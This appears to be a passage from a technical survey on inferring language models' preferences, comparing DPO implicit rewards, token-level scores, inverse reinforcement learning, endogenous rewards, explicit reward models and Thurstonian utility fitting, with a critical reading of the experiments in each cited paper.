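To check the score, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma 2 2B on 360 examples in which the answer to a question about the best thing was one of ten words associated with authority, including "obedience", "hierarchy", "tradition" and "duty". On nine held-out versions of the question, the altered model always replied with one of the ten. The researchers compared it with the original using eight candidate scores. When the test used the same chat formatting as the training, four of the scores, including the weighted one, placed all ten words in the top ten. When the formatting differed, the weighted score tied for best with a variant that weights by q alone. The researchers preferred the weighted score because swapping the two models only flips its sign. It also stayed at zero for words on the other moral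 lists.

This shows that the score detects a large change in what a model actually answers, but it is less sensitive to changes in small probabilities. If tuning raised the probability of a dangerous answer from one in a billion to one in ten thousand, the log ratio would be 11.5 but the weighted score would be only about 0.0006, far below the score for an ordinary shift in wording. This is a problem for anyone auditing a model for rare but serious behaviour, because the weighting suppresses the low-probability answers they need to examine.

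The weighted score is also no longer the reward in the formula. In the three-answer example, it gives A, B and C scores of −0.360, 0.075 and 0.311, so the gaps are 0.435 and 0.236, but the true gaps are both 1. Tuning the reference model on these scores would not produce the trained policy. Weighting preserves the sign, so a positive score still marks an answer that became more probable, but the gaps no longer give choice probabilities, and the ranking can differ from the exact one.

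With Gemma 2 2B as the first model and Llama 3.2 3B as the second, "Freedom" had the highest score of about 85,000 tokens, at 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39, above only the asterisks that set text in bold, which scored low because Gemma often begins its answer with them. The reward therefore seems to favour freedom over love, but it also penalises bold type, and the formula does not distinguish values from formatting habits. Several other high-scoring tokens, such as "Un" and "Har", are fragments that begin longer words.

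Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for every pairing of a Llama 3 model, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, with a Gemma 2 model, from 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and "Love" was always among the bottom two tokens. The gap widened with the size of the Gemma model and, with one exception, with the size of the Llama model. These results rule out a quirk of two particular small models, but they are not independent, because models in a family share much of their training and all the pairings used the same question about the greatest thing ever.

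Preference training only partly removes the difference. The team trained its own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Bringing them close together took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma one did, and 100,000 comparisons did not close its gap with the others. An explicit reward model, which developers train to stand in for human labellers, therefore keeps some of the leanings of the model it started as. Two reward models can disagree even without any disagreement among the labellers.

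### Scores for single tokens

The formulas so far treat a whole answer as one choice, whereas a language model picks one token at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, a sequel to the original DPO paper, work out what the log ratio means for each token. They treat the text so far as a state, s, and the next token as an action, a. Two quantities from reinforcement learning then come in. The value V(s) measures how much reward, net of the KL penalty, the best policy can still expect from s onwards. The Q-function Q(s, a) measures the same thing on the condition that the next token is a. The best policy is

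π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β )

This is the function that turns a language model's logits into probabilities, with Q/β in place of the logits. Any language model's logits can therefore serve as the Q-function of some reward, which is the any-two-models result again on the scale of tokens. For the log ratio of a single token, the algebra gives

β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V(next state) − V(s)

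A token's log ratio is therefore its own reward plus the change it makes to the prospects of the answer. Suppose beta is 1 and the reference model begins an answer with "Yes" or "No" with equal probability. Each opening has one fixed ending, with a reward of 2 after "Yes" and 0 after "No". The best policy begins with "Yes" 88% of the time, so "Yes" has a log ratio of 0.57 and "No" has one of −1.43. The endings have log ratios of zero because the first token determines them. The whole difference of 2 therefore appears in the log ratios of the first token, although the reward comes at the end.

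Token scores are therefore useful for finding the tokens that made a response better or worse. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on summaries of forum posts, then scored two summaries of a post about a job offer. In one, they had changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The scores dropped at the false details and barely moved elsewhere, even though the training labels covered only whole summaries. The evidence is a few examples that the researchers inspected by eye.

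Token scores can't show where in an answer a reward was given. Rafailov and colleagues count two token-level rewards as equivalent if one equals the other plus Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), where Φ is any function of the text so far. Reinforcement learning researchers call this potential shaping. Over a whole answer, the added terms cancel except for an amount that depends on the prompt. As with rewards for whole answers, neither behaviour nor preference data can distinguish equivalent token-level rewards. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that shaping combined with a change of scale multiplies the total reward of a course of action by a positive factor and adds a constant, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does to a temperature.

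Economists knew about this limit long before language models. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces it to 2002 work by Magnac and Thesmar on people who make a series of choices over time, and states that behaviour alone determines a reward only up to a potential. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives every reward that fits a given policy. Each is a multiple of the policy's log probability, plus an arbitrary function of the current state, minus the discounted value that function is expected to have in the next state. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, shows that an observer can determine the reward up to a constant by watching agents with the same reward act in environments with different dynamics, or discount the future at different rates. Text generation offers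 little scope for this, since adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text.

The token-level view also implies that searching for an optimal policy's most probable continuation is the same as searching for the one with the highest penalised reward. Rafailov and colleagues tried beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step. Using five beams raised the DPO model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, by 10 to 15%. With more beams, the win rate fell and the summaries became very long. The answers with the highest implicit reward were therefore not the best ones, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of over-optimisation.

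### Why preferred answers can lose probability

The DPO loss permits the probability of preferred answers to fall, and people who train models with it often see this happen. Rafailov and colleagues explain why one should expect it. Average the implicit reward over answers drawn from the reference model, and the result is

−β × (KL divergence of the reference model from the trained policy)

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average starts at zero and must fall as soon as the policy changes. In the three-answer example it ends at −0.284 because A, which the reference model gives 70% of the time, lost probability, even though B and C both gained it.

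Before DPO, developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers, which makes those answers typical of its outputs. If this fine-tuning succeeds, the average implicit reward over preferred answers is close to the average over the reference model's outputs, so it has to fall too. When Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned first in their experiment, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected answers both declined while the margin between them grew. When they skipped fine-tuning, the average showed no clear trend and the rewards of preferred answers stayed above zero. The argument holds only as far as the reference model matches the preferred answers, and it concerns their average, so the rewards of individual answers can still rise. The lost probability goes to answers that appear nowhere in the data, which the team says could cause over-fitting.

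The sign of an implicit reward therefore doesn't show whether an answer is good or bad. A preferred answer with an implicit reward of −5 may be one that the reference model had memorised. The mean implicit reward over answers drawn from the trained policy is beta times a KL divergence in the other direction, so it can't be negative. In the example it is 0.335. A finding that a model's own answers score well on its own implicit reward would follow from the algebra, whatever the model was trained to do.

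### Inferring a reward from samples

Inverse reinforcement learning fits a scorer to pairs of sampled answers, counting the trained model's answer as better than the original model's. The odds that y₁ came from the trained model and y₂ from the original, rather than the reverse, depend only on the difference between their log ratios. With unlimited samples, a flexible enough scorer that uses the Bradley-Terry formula would therefore recover the log ratio itself, with beta set to 1. In practice the scorer is small and uses only a limited set of each answer's features, which makes it less exact but easier to inspect.

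The fitted reward is underdetermined in all the ways the log ratio is, and in some others. When Joselowitz and colleagues extracted a reward from their 70-million-parameter model, they saved the scorer after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of the saved versions separated toxic from non-toxic text about equally well but assigned quite different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic text, and others mainly rewarded clean text. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the versions could represent the range of human preferences and a user could pick one. But the variation came from successive stages of one fit to one dataset, not from people with differing preferences. The zero point was also arbitrary. Both the 70-million-parameter model and a 410-million-parameter model had been trained to avoid toxic text, but the scorer for the smaller model gave toxic sentences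 an average of 1.07 and clean ones 11.06, while the averages for the larger model were −18.63 and 7.10.

A practical test is to train a fresh model on the recovered reward. For the smaller model, the share of toxic outputs on one benchmark was 5.6% before any toxicity training, 4.2% after training on the true reward and 4.1% after training on the recovered one. For the larger model the figures were 6.8%, 6.1% and 6.1%. The recovered reward reduced toxicity as much as the original, within the noise of the measurement. When the original training had gone badly, extraction failed too, and accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50%, the level expected from guessing.

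Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to reduce the ambiguity by concentrating on hard pairs. During training, their method, failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning, finds pairs that the scorer ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It then trains a second, corrective part of the scorer on these pairs under a stricter rule, for instance that the preferred answer must outscore the other by a larger margin. The threshold for what counts as a failure tightens over time, so that the method corrects gross errors first. In a variant, external toxicity labels identify the failures.

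The paper proves that the stricter rule leaves fewer reward functions in contention, as it must, because adding constraints to a problem can only remove solutions. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the remaining solutions are closer to the truth, and the paper's results show that they may not be. On outputs of a 410-million-parameter model, the best version that found failures by itself raised the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 0.760 to 0.802. STARC measures the distance between recovered and true scores after removing differences of scale and zero point. By that measure, the same version did worse than the standard method, with a distance of 0.822 against 0.709. According to the paper's text, this version has the lowest distance, but in its results table the lowest distance, 0.628, belongs to a version that used the external labels. That version's F1 score was no better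 than the standard method's.

These measures can disagree because a classifier only has to separate toxic text from clean text. A reward also has to get the differences in score right within each group, since training on it will push a model towards whatever scores highest. So an extracted reward can classify text with high accuracy, including the 85% that Joselowitz and colleagues report, and still be a poor reconstruction of the true reward. The failure-aware method did better on the retraining test, where a model trained on its reward produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for the standard method's reward and 4% for the true one. These results all concern toxicity in models with fewer than half a billion parameters, where the researchers knew which objective they were looking for.

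### A reward from ordinary text prediction

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, dispense with preference data and with the second model. They claim that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward, which they call the endogenous reward. Their argument treats the training text as the behaviour of an expert. One form of inverse reinforcement learning looks for the Q-function that makes the expert's choices most likely. Next-token training looks for the logits that make the training text most likely. These are the same problem, so the logits solve both, and a standard formula converts a Q-function into rewards for single tokens. Added up over a whole answer, the value terms cancel and leave

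α log π(y | x) + V(x)

Here α is a temperature with the same role as beta, and V(x) depends only on the prompt. Endogenous reward therefore ranks answers to the same prompt by their raw probability. This corresponds to the last row of the table above, with a reference model that gives every answer the same probability.

The equivalence is mathematically sound, but treating the result as a measure of quality assumes that the expert behaves optimally, or nearly so, for the true reward. This assumption may be tolerable for a curated set of good answers. For text collected from the web, it means that people write things in proportion to how good they are. Li and colleagues accept the implication that answers frequent in the training data get a higher reward. A popular misconception would then outscore a little-known truth. In the three-answer example, the reference model gives A most often, so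 its endogenous reward ranks A first, although A has the lowest true reward.

Li and colleagues concede that nobody can recover the true reward this way, even with perfect knowledge of the expert, and they limit their guarantee to comparisons between answers to the same prompt. They bound the error in the predicted choice probabilities by αHε/2, where H is the length of the answer in tokens and ε is the largest error in the model's log probability for any token. The bound is 25 if α is 1, ε is 0.1 and the answer has 500 tokens. Since an error in a probability can't exceed 1, the guarantee is of little use for answers of ordinary length.

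Their experiments went better than this suggests. On a benchmark of answer pairs, the endogenous reward of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 70.2%, about the same as the best explicit reward model they tested, at 70.1%. The Qwen model had already been tuned to follow instructions, so its probabilities reflected more than raw text. The reward also changes with the instructions the model receives. It agreed with academic preferences 77% of the time under a prompt that favoured academic answers, but only 30% of the time under a prompt that favoured entertainment. Li and colleagues present this as a benefit, because users can steer the scorer. It also means that a model has a separate endogenous reward for each prompt.

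Li and colleagues also trained a mathematics model on its own endogenous reward, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The derivation of that reward assumes an objective with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers, and under that objective a model is already optimal for its own endogenous reward. It can improve only if training reduces or drops the bonus, as Li and colleagues do in their proof. Training then concentrates probability on answers that were already likely. If the reference model in the three-answer example trains on its own log probabilities, with α and β both at 1, the best policy squares the old probabilities and rescales them, which raises A from 70% to 91%. This helps in mathematics because the likeliest answer is often correct. Li and colleagues point out that repeating the process gives no further improvement, because the new policy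 is already optimal for the reward.

In open-ended writing, the most likely answer is often the dullest. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* that, without any bonus or penalty, the policy that maximises the endogenous reward always picks the most probable token. They call the drift towards stock phrases triviality bias. They also had three language models mark the outstanding sentences in 10,000 generated texts. These sentences had a slightly lower average reward than the rest, −1.11 against −1.08. Of the sentences ranked highest by reward in each text, 20.7% were marked as outstanding.

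Their correction brings back a reference model. They fine-tune a general model on good writing and call its probabilities before and after this π_b and π_s. The corrected reward for a token is

log π_s + k × (1 − π_s)^λ × log (π_s / π_b)

The last factor is the log ratio, which is high for tokens that the fine-tuning made more likely. The factor before it shrinks to zero for tokens that the model was already almost certain to produce. The researchers choose the values of k and λ. With this reward, 35.8% of the top-ranked sentences were among the marked ones. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 67.8 on a test of literary writing, compared with 64.6 for the plain endogenous reward and 63.1 before reinforcement learning. Most of the other gains were smaller. Language models also judged these tests.

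Wang and colleagues kept the log probability in the formula partly because the log ratio becomes unstable when π_b is tiny, the same problem that filled Christian and colleagues' ranking with junk. When they removed the log probability and trained on the correction alone, the score on a test of long-form writing dropped from 86.3 to 76.2, below the model's score of 83.1 before reinforcement learning. The complete formula works better as a training signal than either part, but it no longer solves the inverse reinforcement learning problem, because its derivation does not establish that either the fine-tuned model or the people who wrote its training text are optimal for the corrected reward.

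## How well does the implicit reward rank answers it has not seen?

Preference training fits an implicit reward to a limited set of answer pairs, but anyone who uses that reward to extract a model's preferences wants it to apply to other answers too. The usual test is ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs not used in training for which the reward gives the preferred answer the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 50%. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the gap between them.

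The implicit reward is naturally compared with an explicit reward model built from the same language model. The explicit model takes the hidden representation of the prompt and answer, a list of numbers the network has computed by the last token, and combines them into one score using learned weights. Both can be trained on the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, both should rank answers the same way, so a difference on new pairs shows how each generalises from limited data.

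### Early evidence of a gap

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts. It compares explicit reward models with DPO models at three sizes, from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same 92,858 comparisons in the same order. The explicit models' accuracy on validation pairs rose with size, from 63% to 67% to 69%. DPO's implicit reward was less accurate at every size and with all four random seeds. The validation pairs were a demanding test because they covered 241 pairings of summary sources, while the training pairs covered only 47.

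Huang and colleagues suspected three causes of the gap. DPO's loss applies to every token, while an explicit model's applies only at the final one. DPO's loss also contains beta. And DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens to change a score as much as an explicit model can by adjusting a few weights. The team used the same learning rate for both methods, so part of the gap may exist because that rate suited explicit models better.

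Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tuned each method separately and found that explicit reward models were more accurate than implicit rewards, mainly on unfamiliar data. They trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on one of three preference datasets at a time, then tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others. Across the nine combinations of model and training set, both methods averaged about 77% accuracy on the held-out pairs. On the other datasets, the explicit models averaged 66% and the implicit rewards 63%.

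Both kinds of reward therefore lost more than ten points of accuracy on unfamiliar data, several times the difference between them. But the difference was consistent there, with the explicit model more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons, against 52% on familiar data. With Gemma-7B trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, the implicit reward was 3.6 points more accurate than the explicit model on held-out pairs from the same source and 2 points less accurate on pairs from elsewhere.

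### New wording and new subjects

The datasets in these comparisons differ in many ways at once. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) separated changes of wording from changes of subject. They trained an explicit and an implicit reward model from each of six Gemma, Qwen and Llama language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The training data were 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset labelled by GPT-4. Both kinds of reward model reached over 99% accuracy on the training pairs.

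The team then tested them on 200 held-out pairs, on the same pairs after GPT-4.1 reworded or translated the answers, and on pairs of answers to mathematics and coding problems. They checked 40 reworded answers by hand and judged that 39 kept their meaning. The table shows average accuracy over the six models, with three training runs each.

| Test pairs | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
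|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held out | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same, reworded | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| The same, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| The same, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit model was more accurate in all 18 runs on both the original held-out pairs and the reworded ones. But rewording lowered the accuracy of both kinds of reward by 6 to 7 points, so it hardly changed the gap, and translation narrowed it. Razin and colleagues attribute the original gap to wording as well, because held-out answers often resemble training answers in meaning but use different words. This is plausible, but the chat results alone don't establish it.

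Razin and colleagues found clearer evidence in a second experiment, in which they trained the same six models on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH. Both kinds of reward were 97% accurate on held-out pairs from that dataset. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the explicit rewards were 99% accurate and the implicit rewards 52%, barely better than guessing. The team counts the switch between datasets as a change of wording, although the problems differ too.

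The implicit rewards trained on chat had scored 74% on those same RewardBench pairs, which means that training on mathematics gave less accurate rankings of mathematical answers than training on chat. That would be strange if the scores measured correctness, so in at least one of the two cases the implicit reward was probably responding to a stylistic feature that correlated with right or wrong answers.

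Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit rewards do as well or better on new subjects. The advantage isn't dependable. Lin and colleagues also used RewardBench, and when they trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward was 83% accurate on the reasoning section and the implicit reward was 72% accurate. When they trained it on conversations from Chatbot Arena instead, the implicit reward was 74% accurate and the explicit reward 62%.

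### How training on one answer changes the score of another

Razin and colleagues explain the effect of wording by calculating how one training step changes the reward of an answer outside the training data. To simplify the algebra, they held the hidden representations fixed and let only the final layer learn. For an explicit model, the change in an unseen answer's reward is proportional to

h(new) · [h(preferred) − h(rejected)]

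where h is the hidden representation of an answer together with its prompt, and the dot multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The reward rises if the new answer's representation resembles that of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected one. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so a paraphrase of the preferred answer usually gains reward too, even if the two have no words in common.

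With an implicit reward, the change in a new answer's reward depends on its specific tokens. The formula compares every token of the new answer with every token of the training answers. If a token matches one in the preferred answer and the contexts are similar, the new answer gains reward. If the tokens differ but either would fit in the other's place, the new answer can lose reward, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so raising one token's probability can lower the other's.

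Suppose a model can answer a question with one of four words, beta is 1, and training on a pair that prefers "yes" to "no" raises the logit of "yes" by 1 and lowers that of "no" by 1.

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.400 | 0.758 | 0.639 |
| no | 0.400 | 0.103 | −1.361 |
| certainly | 0.100 | 0.070 | −0.361 |
| nope | 0.100 | 0.070 | −0.361 |

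"Certainly" means the same as "yes", but it loses probability and gets the same implicit reward as "nope". Razin and colleagues prove that, with fixed representations and one-token answers, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at 50% on pairs of words that never appeared as training answers, however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can rank such pairs correctly if its representations separate the two meanings.

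They then tested this with every parameter free to change. They trained four small language models on prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers expressed agreement, as in "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement, as in "My judgement: no". Both kinds of reward ranked these answers perfectly, including on new prompts. When they replaced the answers with paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit reward models remained 100% accurate, but the implicit rewards' accuracy fell to about 2%.

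An accuracy of 2% means that the implicit reward almost always ranked disagreement above agreement, the reverse of what it had learned. The choice of phrases may have contributed, because two of the four rejected training answers begin with "My", and so do both of the preferred paraphrases. An implicit reward that had learned to penalise "My" as an opening would score those paraphrases too low. That fits the proposed mechanism, but it also suggests that other paraphrases might have produced an accuracy closer to 50%.

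Razin and colleagues also tested some of the causes that Huang and colleagues had suspected. They trained an explicit model on the average representation of all the answer's tokens instead of just the last token's, removed the reference model from the implicit reward, and varied beta and the learning rate. The pattern persisted in each of these checks, which they ran on Llama-3.1-8B. A third kind of reward model scores an answer by the probability that the language model replies "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. It behaved much like the explicit ones. After training on UltraFeedback, it was 71% accurate on held-out pairs and 67% on the reworded and translated ones.

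### Is judging harder for a model that also has to write?

Some researchers had offered a different explanation for the gap. Raising an answer's implicit reward means raising its probability, so DPO trains one model both to judge answers and to write them. In many tasks, recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one. An explicit reward model only has to recognise it, which might be why it does better.

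Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can rank answers accurately even if the model has not learned to write correct ones. Suppose beta is 1 and a reference model gives every correct answer a probability of one in a billion. If training triples those probabilities, the log ratio is 1.1 for each correct answer and stays close to zero for incorrect ones. The implicit reward then ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, but the model will still almost never write a correct answer.

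To test this, the researchers used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in a large network. The researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with a valid route as the preferred answer and an invalid one as the rejected. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward was 99.3% accurate and the explicit reward model 98.0%. The DPO-trained model also wrote one route for each network, including those it had trained on, and none was valid.

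The result shows that an implicit reward can rank answers accurately even when the model itself would almost never give the better one, so it doesn't have to learn to generate good answers before it can judge them. Having to both generate and judge may still cause difficulty in open-ended tasks, where answers can't be clearly divided into correct and incorrect.

### Preferences about words and preferences about content

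Auditors usually want to know about content, such as whether a model favours agreeing with the user, whatever words it uses. In the example, training raised the total probability of the two agreeing answers from 0.5 to 0.828, but an auditor who compared only "certainly" and "nope" would conclude that training had not affected the model's tendency to agree. Adding up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning before taking the log ratio gives 0.50 for agreement and −1.07 for disagreement.

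Each log ratio correctly measures how training changed the probability of one string of words. Measuring a preference about content would require summing the probabilities of all the strings that express that content, and for answers of a few hundred tokens there are too many to list. If rewording an answer changes its reward, the reward is therefore a poor measure of a preference about what the answer says. An auditor can score several paraphrases of each answer and distrust any ranking that depends on the paraphrase. A model's stated choices can also change with wording, so the same precaution applies to them.

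An explicit reward model is a separate scorer that learns the labellers' preferences, so it can predict them accurately without revealing anything about the policy. Replacing the implicit reward with an explicit one therefore doesn't solve the auditor's problem. Ranking accuracy measures agreement with labels, so it can't show why an implicit reward misranks a reworded pair. The trained model may not have extended the labelled preference to the new wording, or it may have done so in a way that the log ratio for those strings doesn't capture.

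### Using implicit rewards to label new pairs

Despite these weaknesses, implicit rewards can be good enough to train on. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had DPO-trained models label their own training data. Their method, DICE, is a form of online DPO that uses the implicit reward to choose the best and worst of 16 answers to each prompt. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. After two rounds, the win rate, corrected for answer length, had risen from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 18.2% to 27.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

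The implicit reward favoured long answers so strongly that the winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. DICE corrects for this by subtracting a penalty for each character, set so that winners and losers have about the same average length. It also mixes pairs from the original preference data into the new data. One round raised Zephyr's win rate to only 13.3% with neither measure, and to 18.9% with the length penalty alone. Gains stopped after about three rounds.

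Chen and colleagues also compared reward models on 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers, using GPT-4o's choices as the standard. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of pairs, compared with 62.4% for an explicit model trained on the same data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 comparisons. They conclude that an implicit reward has an advantage in judging the model's own output. However, the pairs came from DICE's dataset, which paired the answers that the length-corrected implicit reward had scored highest and lowest among 16 answers. This selected the pairs with the widest gaps in that reward, and nobody selected pairs in the same way for the explicit models. Zephyr had also already trained on the prompts.

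When Lin and colleagues ran a similar procedure on new prompts, explicit rewards worked better than implicit ones. Gemma-2B had a length-corrected win rate of 10.1% after ordinary DPO. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9% with labels from an explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward. The algorithm they describe has no length penalty, which may have put the implicit reward at a disadvantage.

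Later work mostly favours explicit models. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) relabelled Anthropic's dialogue pairs with their own reward model, so they knew the true probability of every choice. Explicit models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters estimated these probabilities better than implicit rewards did, and judged newly generated answers more accurately. The probability estimates matter for extraction because they test the size of the gaps between answers as well as their order. However, the true reward was itself an explicit reward model, which could favour scorers of the same form.

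Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models adjust to what a user asks for. For each task, they wrote four answers in different styles, along with prompts that each called for one of the styles. An 8-billion-parameter explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family picked the fitting answer in 62.7% of pairs, while the implicit reward of the family's DPO model picked it in 55.4%. The endogenous reward of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which uses raw probabilities and no preference data, reached 61.3%. The DPO score may be low because the reference model already follows requests about style, and dividing by its probabilities removes much of that information. Qwen is a different base model, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

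Implicit rewards can also be misleading for unfinished answers. Some developers train a model so that the log ratio of a whole solution predicts whether it is correct, then use the running total to score each step. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that this training fits only the final total, so the scores can be accurate for complete solutions but misleading for individual steps.

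Even if accuracy on complete answers rises, the model may not write better ones. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) tracked the implicit reward's accuracy on held-out pairs and the policy's win rate against the reference model during DPO training on Anthropic's dialogue data. As the policy moved away from the reference model, accuracy kept improving, but the win rate peaked and then declined. In a reinforcement learning run with an explicit reward model, reward and win rate rose together. The held-out pairs come from the same fixed dataset as the training pairs, so we can't use accuracy on them to detect when the policy has shifted probability to poor answers outside that dataset.

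## How are preferences inferred from the choices a model makes?

An auditor with no reference model and no access to probabilities can still ask a language model to choose. The auditor presents options from a list two at a time in a forced choice, which allows only the answer "A" or "B". After many answers, the auditor fits a statistical model to how often the language model chose each option, which gives each option a single utility. Because both options appear in the same prompt, this method can also compare different tasks, which implicit rewards can't.

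### Fitting utilities to answers

Suppose the options are $5,000, a kayak and a coffee mug. The auditor asks about each pair 20 times, ten times with one option listed first and ten times with the other, because many models favour options listed in a particular position. Each question starts a new conversation, so earlier answers can't influence later ones. Say the model chooses the money over the kayak in 17 of 20 answers, the kayak over the mug in 15, and the money over the mug in 19.

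The Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, accounts for such mixed answers by letting an option's value vary from one occasion to the next. At each choice, the value of option x is a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the option with the higher draw wins. This gives

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

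For simplicity, let every variance be 0.5, so that the denominator is 1. A frequency of 85% then corresponds to a gap of 1.04 between the means, 75% to a gap of 0.67, and 95% to a gap of 1.64. The first two gaps add up to 1.71, slightly more than the third, so no set of means reproduces all three frequencies exactly. Spreading the discrepancy evenly over the gaps gives means of 0 for the mug, 0.65 for the kayak and 1.67 for the money. The table compares the frequencies these means predict with the observed ones, and does the same for a less consistent chooser, who picks the money over the mug only 12 times in 20.

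| Comparison | Observed | Fitted | Observed, less consistent chooser | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money over kayak | 85% | 84% | 85% | 71% |
| Kayak over mug | 75% | 74% | 75% | 57% |
| Money over mug | 95% | 95% | 60% | 77% |

The less consistent chooser still ranks money above the kayak and the kayak above the mug, with no cycle, but the fitted frequencies are off by 14 to 18 percentage points. A poor fit can therefore reveal inconsistency that a check for cycles would not detect.

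With equal variances, the Thurstonian and Bradley-Terry models make nearly the same predictions. Given the figures of 85% and 75%, the Thurstonian model predicts that the money beats the mug 96% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts 94%. Separate variances matter when a language model's choices are more erratic for some options than for others. Suppose option A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while B and C have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1. A then beats B 69% of the time, B almost always beats C, and A beats C 84% of the time. These rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, so no Bradley-Terry scores can fit them.

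### 500 outcomes and 23 models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this procedure to argue that language models have value systems. The team, mostly from the Center for AI Safety and the University of Pennsylvania, wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes. Some concern the model itself, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others concern everyone, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid striking the Earth. The team asked 18 open and 5 proprietary chat models which "implied state of the world" they would prefer. The most capable were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others from 2024, so the results describe models several generations old.

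Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so asking about each pair 20 times would require about 2.5 million answers per model. Mazeika and colleagues asked about only 8,965 pairs, or about 7%. They first compared every outcome with two others chosen at random and fitted a set of utilities to the answers. In each later round they added up to 500 pairs and refitted the utilities, favouring pairs whose fitted mean utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. Close pairs are more informative because the model's choice is already easy to predict when the utilities are far apart. They tested the fitted utilities on other pairs, drawn at random.

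They measured coherence by confidence, cycles and accuracy. Confidence is the share of answers that go to the more popular option in a pair, and they treat a high average as a sign of completeness. A cycle is a triple in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs for which the fitted utilities correctly predict the more popular option.

As a baseline, Mazeika and colleagues ran the same analysis on random answers. Average confidence was 58.7%, because 20 random answers rarely split exactly ten to ten, and accuracy was 50.3%. GPT-4o's average confidence was 90.3% and its accuracy was 92.0%. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle. Accuracy correlated at 0.76 with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which the team used to measure scale.

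These figures show that the larger models do not answer at random, but they are weaker evidence of how well a utility function describes the choices. Accuracy counts only which option won more often, so a prediction of 55% is correct even if the observed frequency is 95%. Many of the random pairs are also easy, because the list of options ranges from kayaks to asteroid strikes. A later section reports tests that compare a single utility function with richer alternatives.

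The rise with scale also has more than one explanation. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems "emerge" as models grow, but a more capable model also understands the 500 descriptions better and follows the instructions more reliably, and either would make its answers more orderly. Orderly answers need not express values, since a single ordering also fitted Chawla and colleagues' comparisons of city populations.

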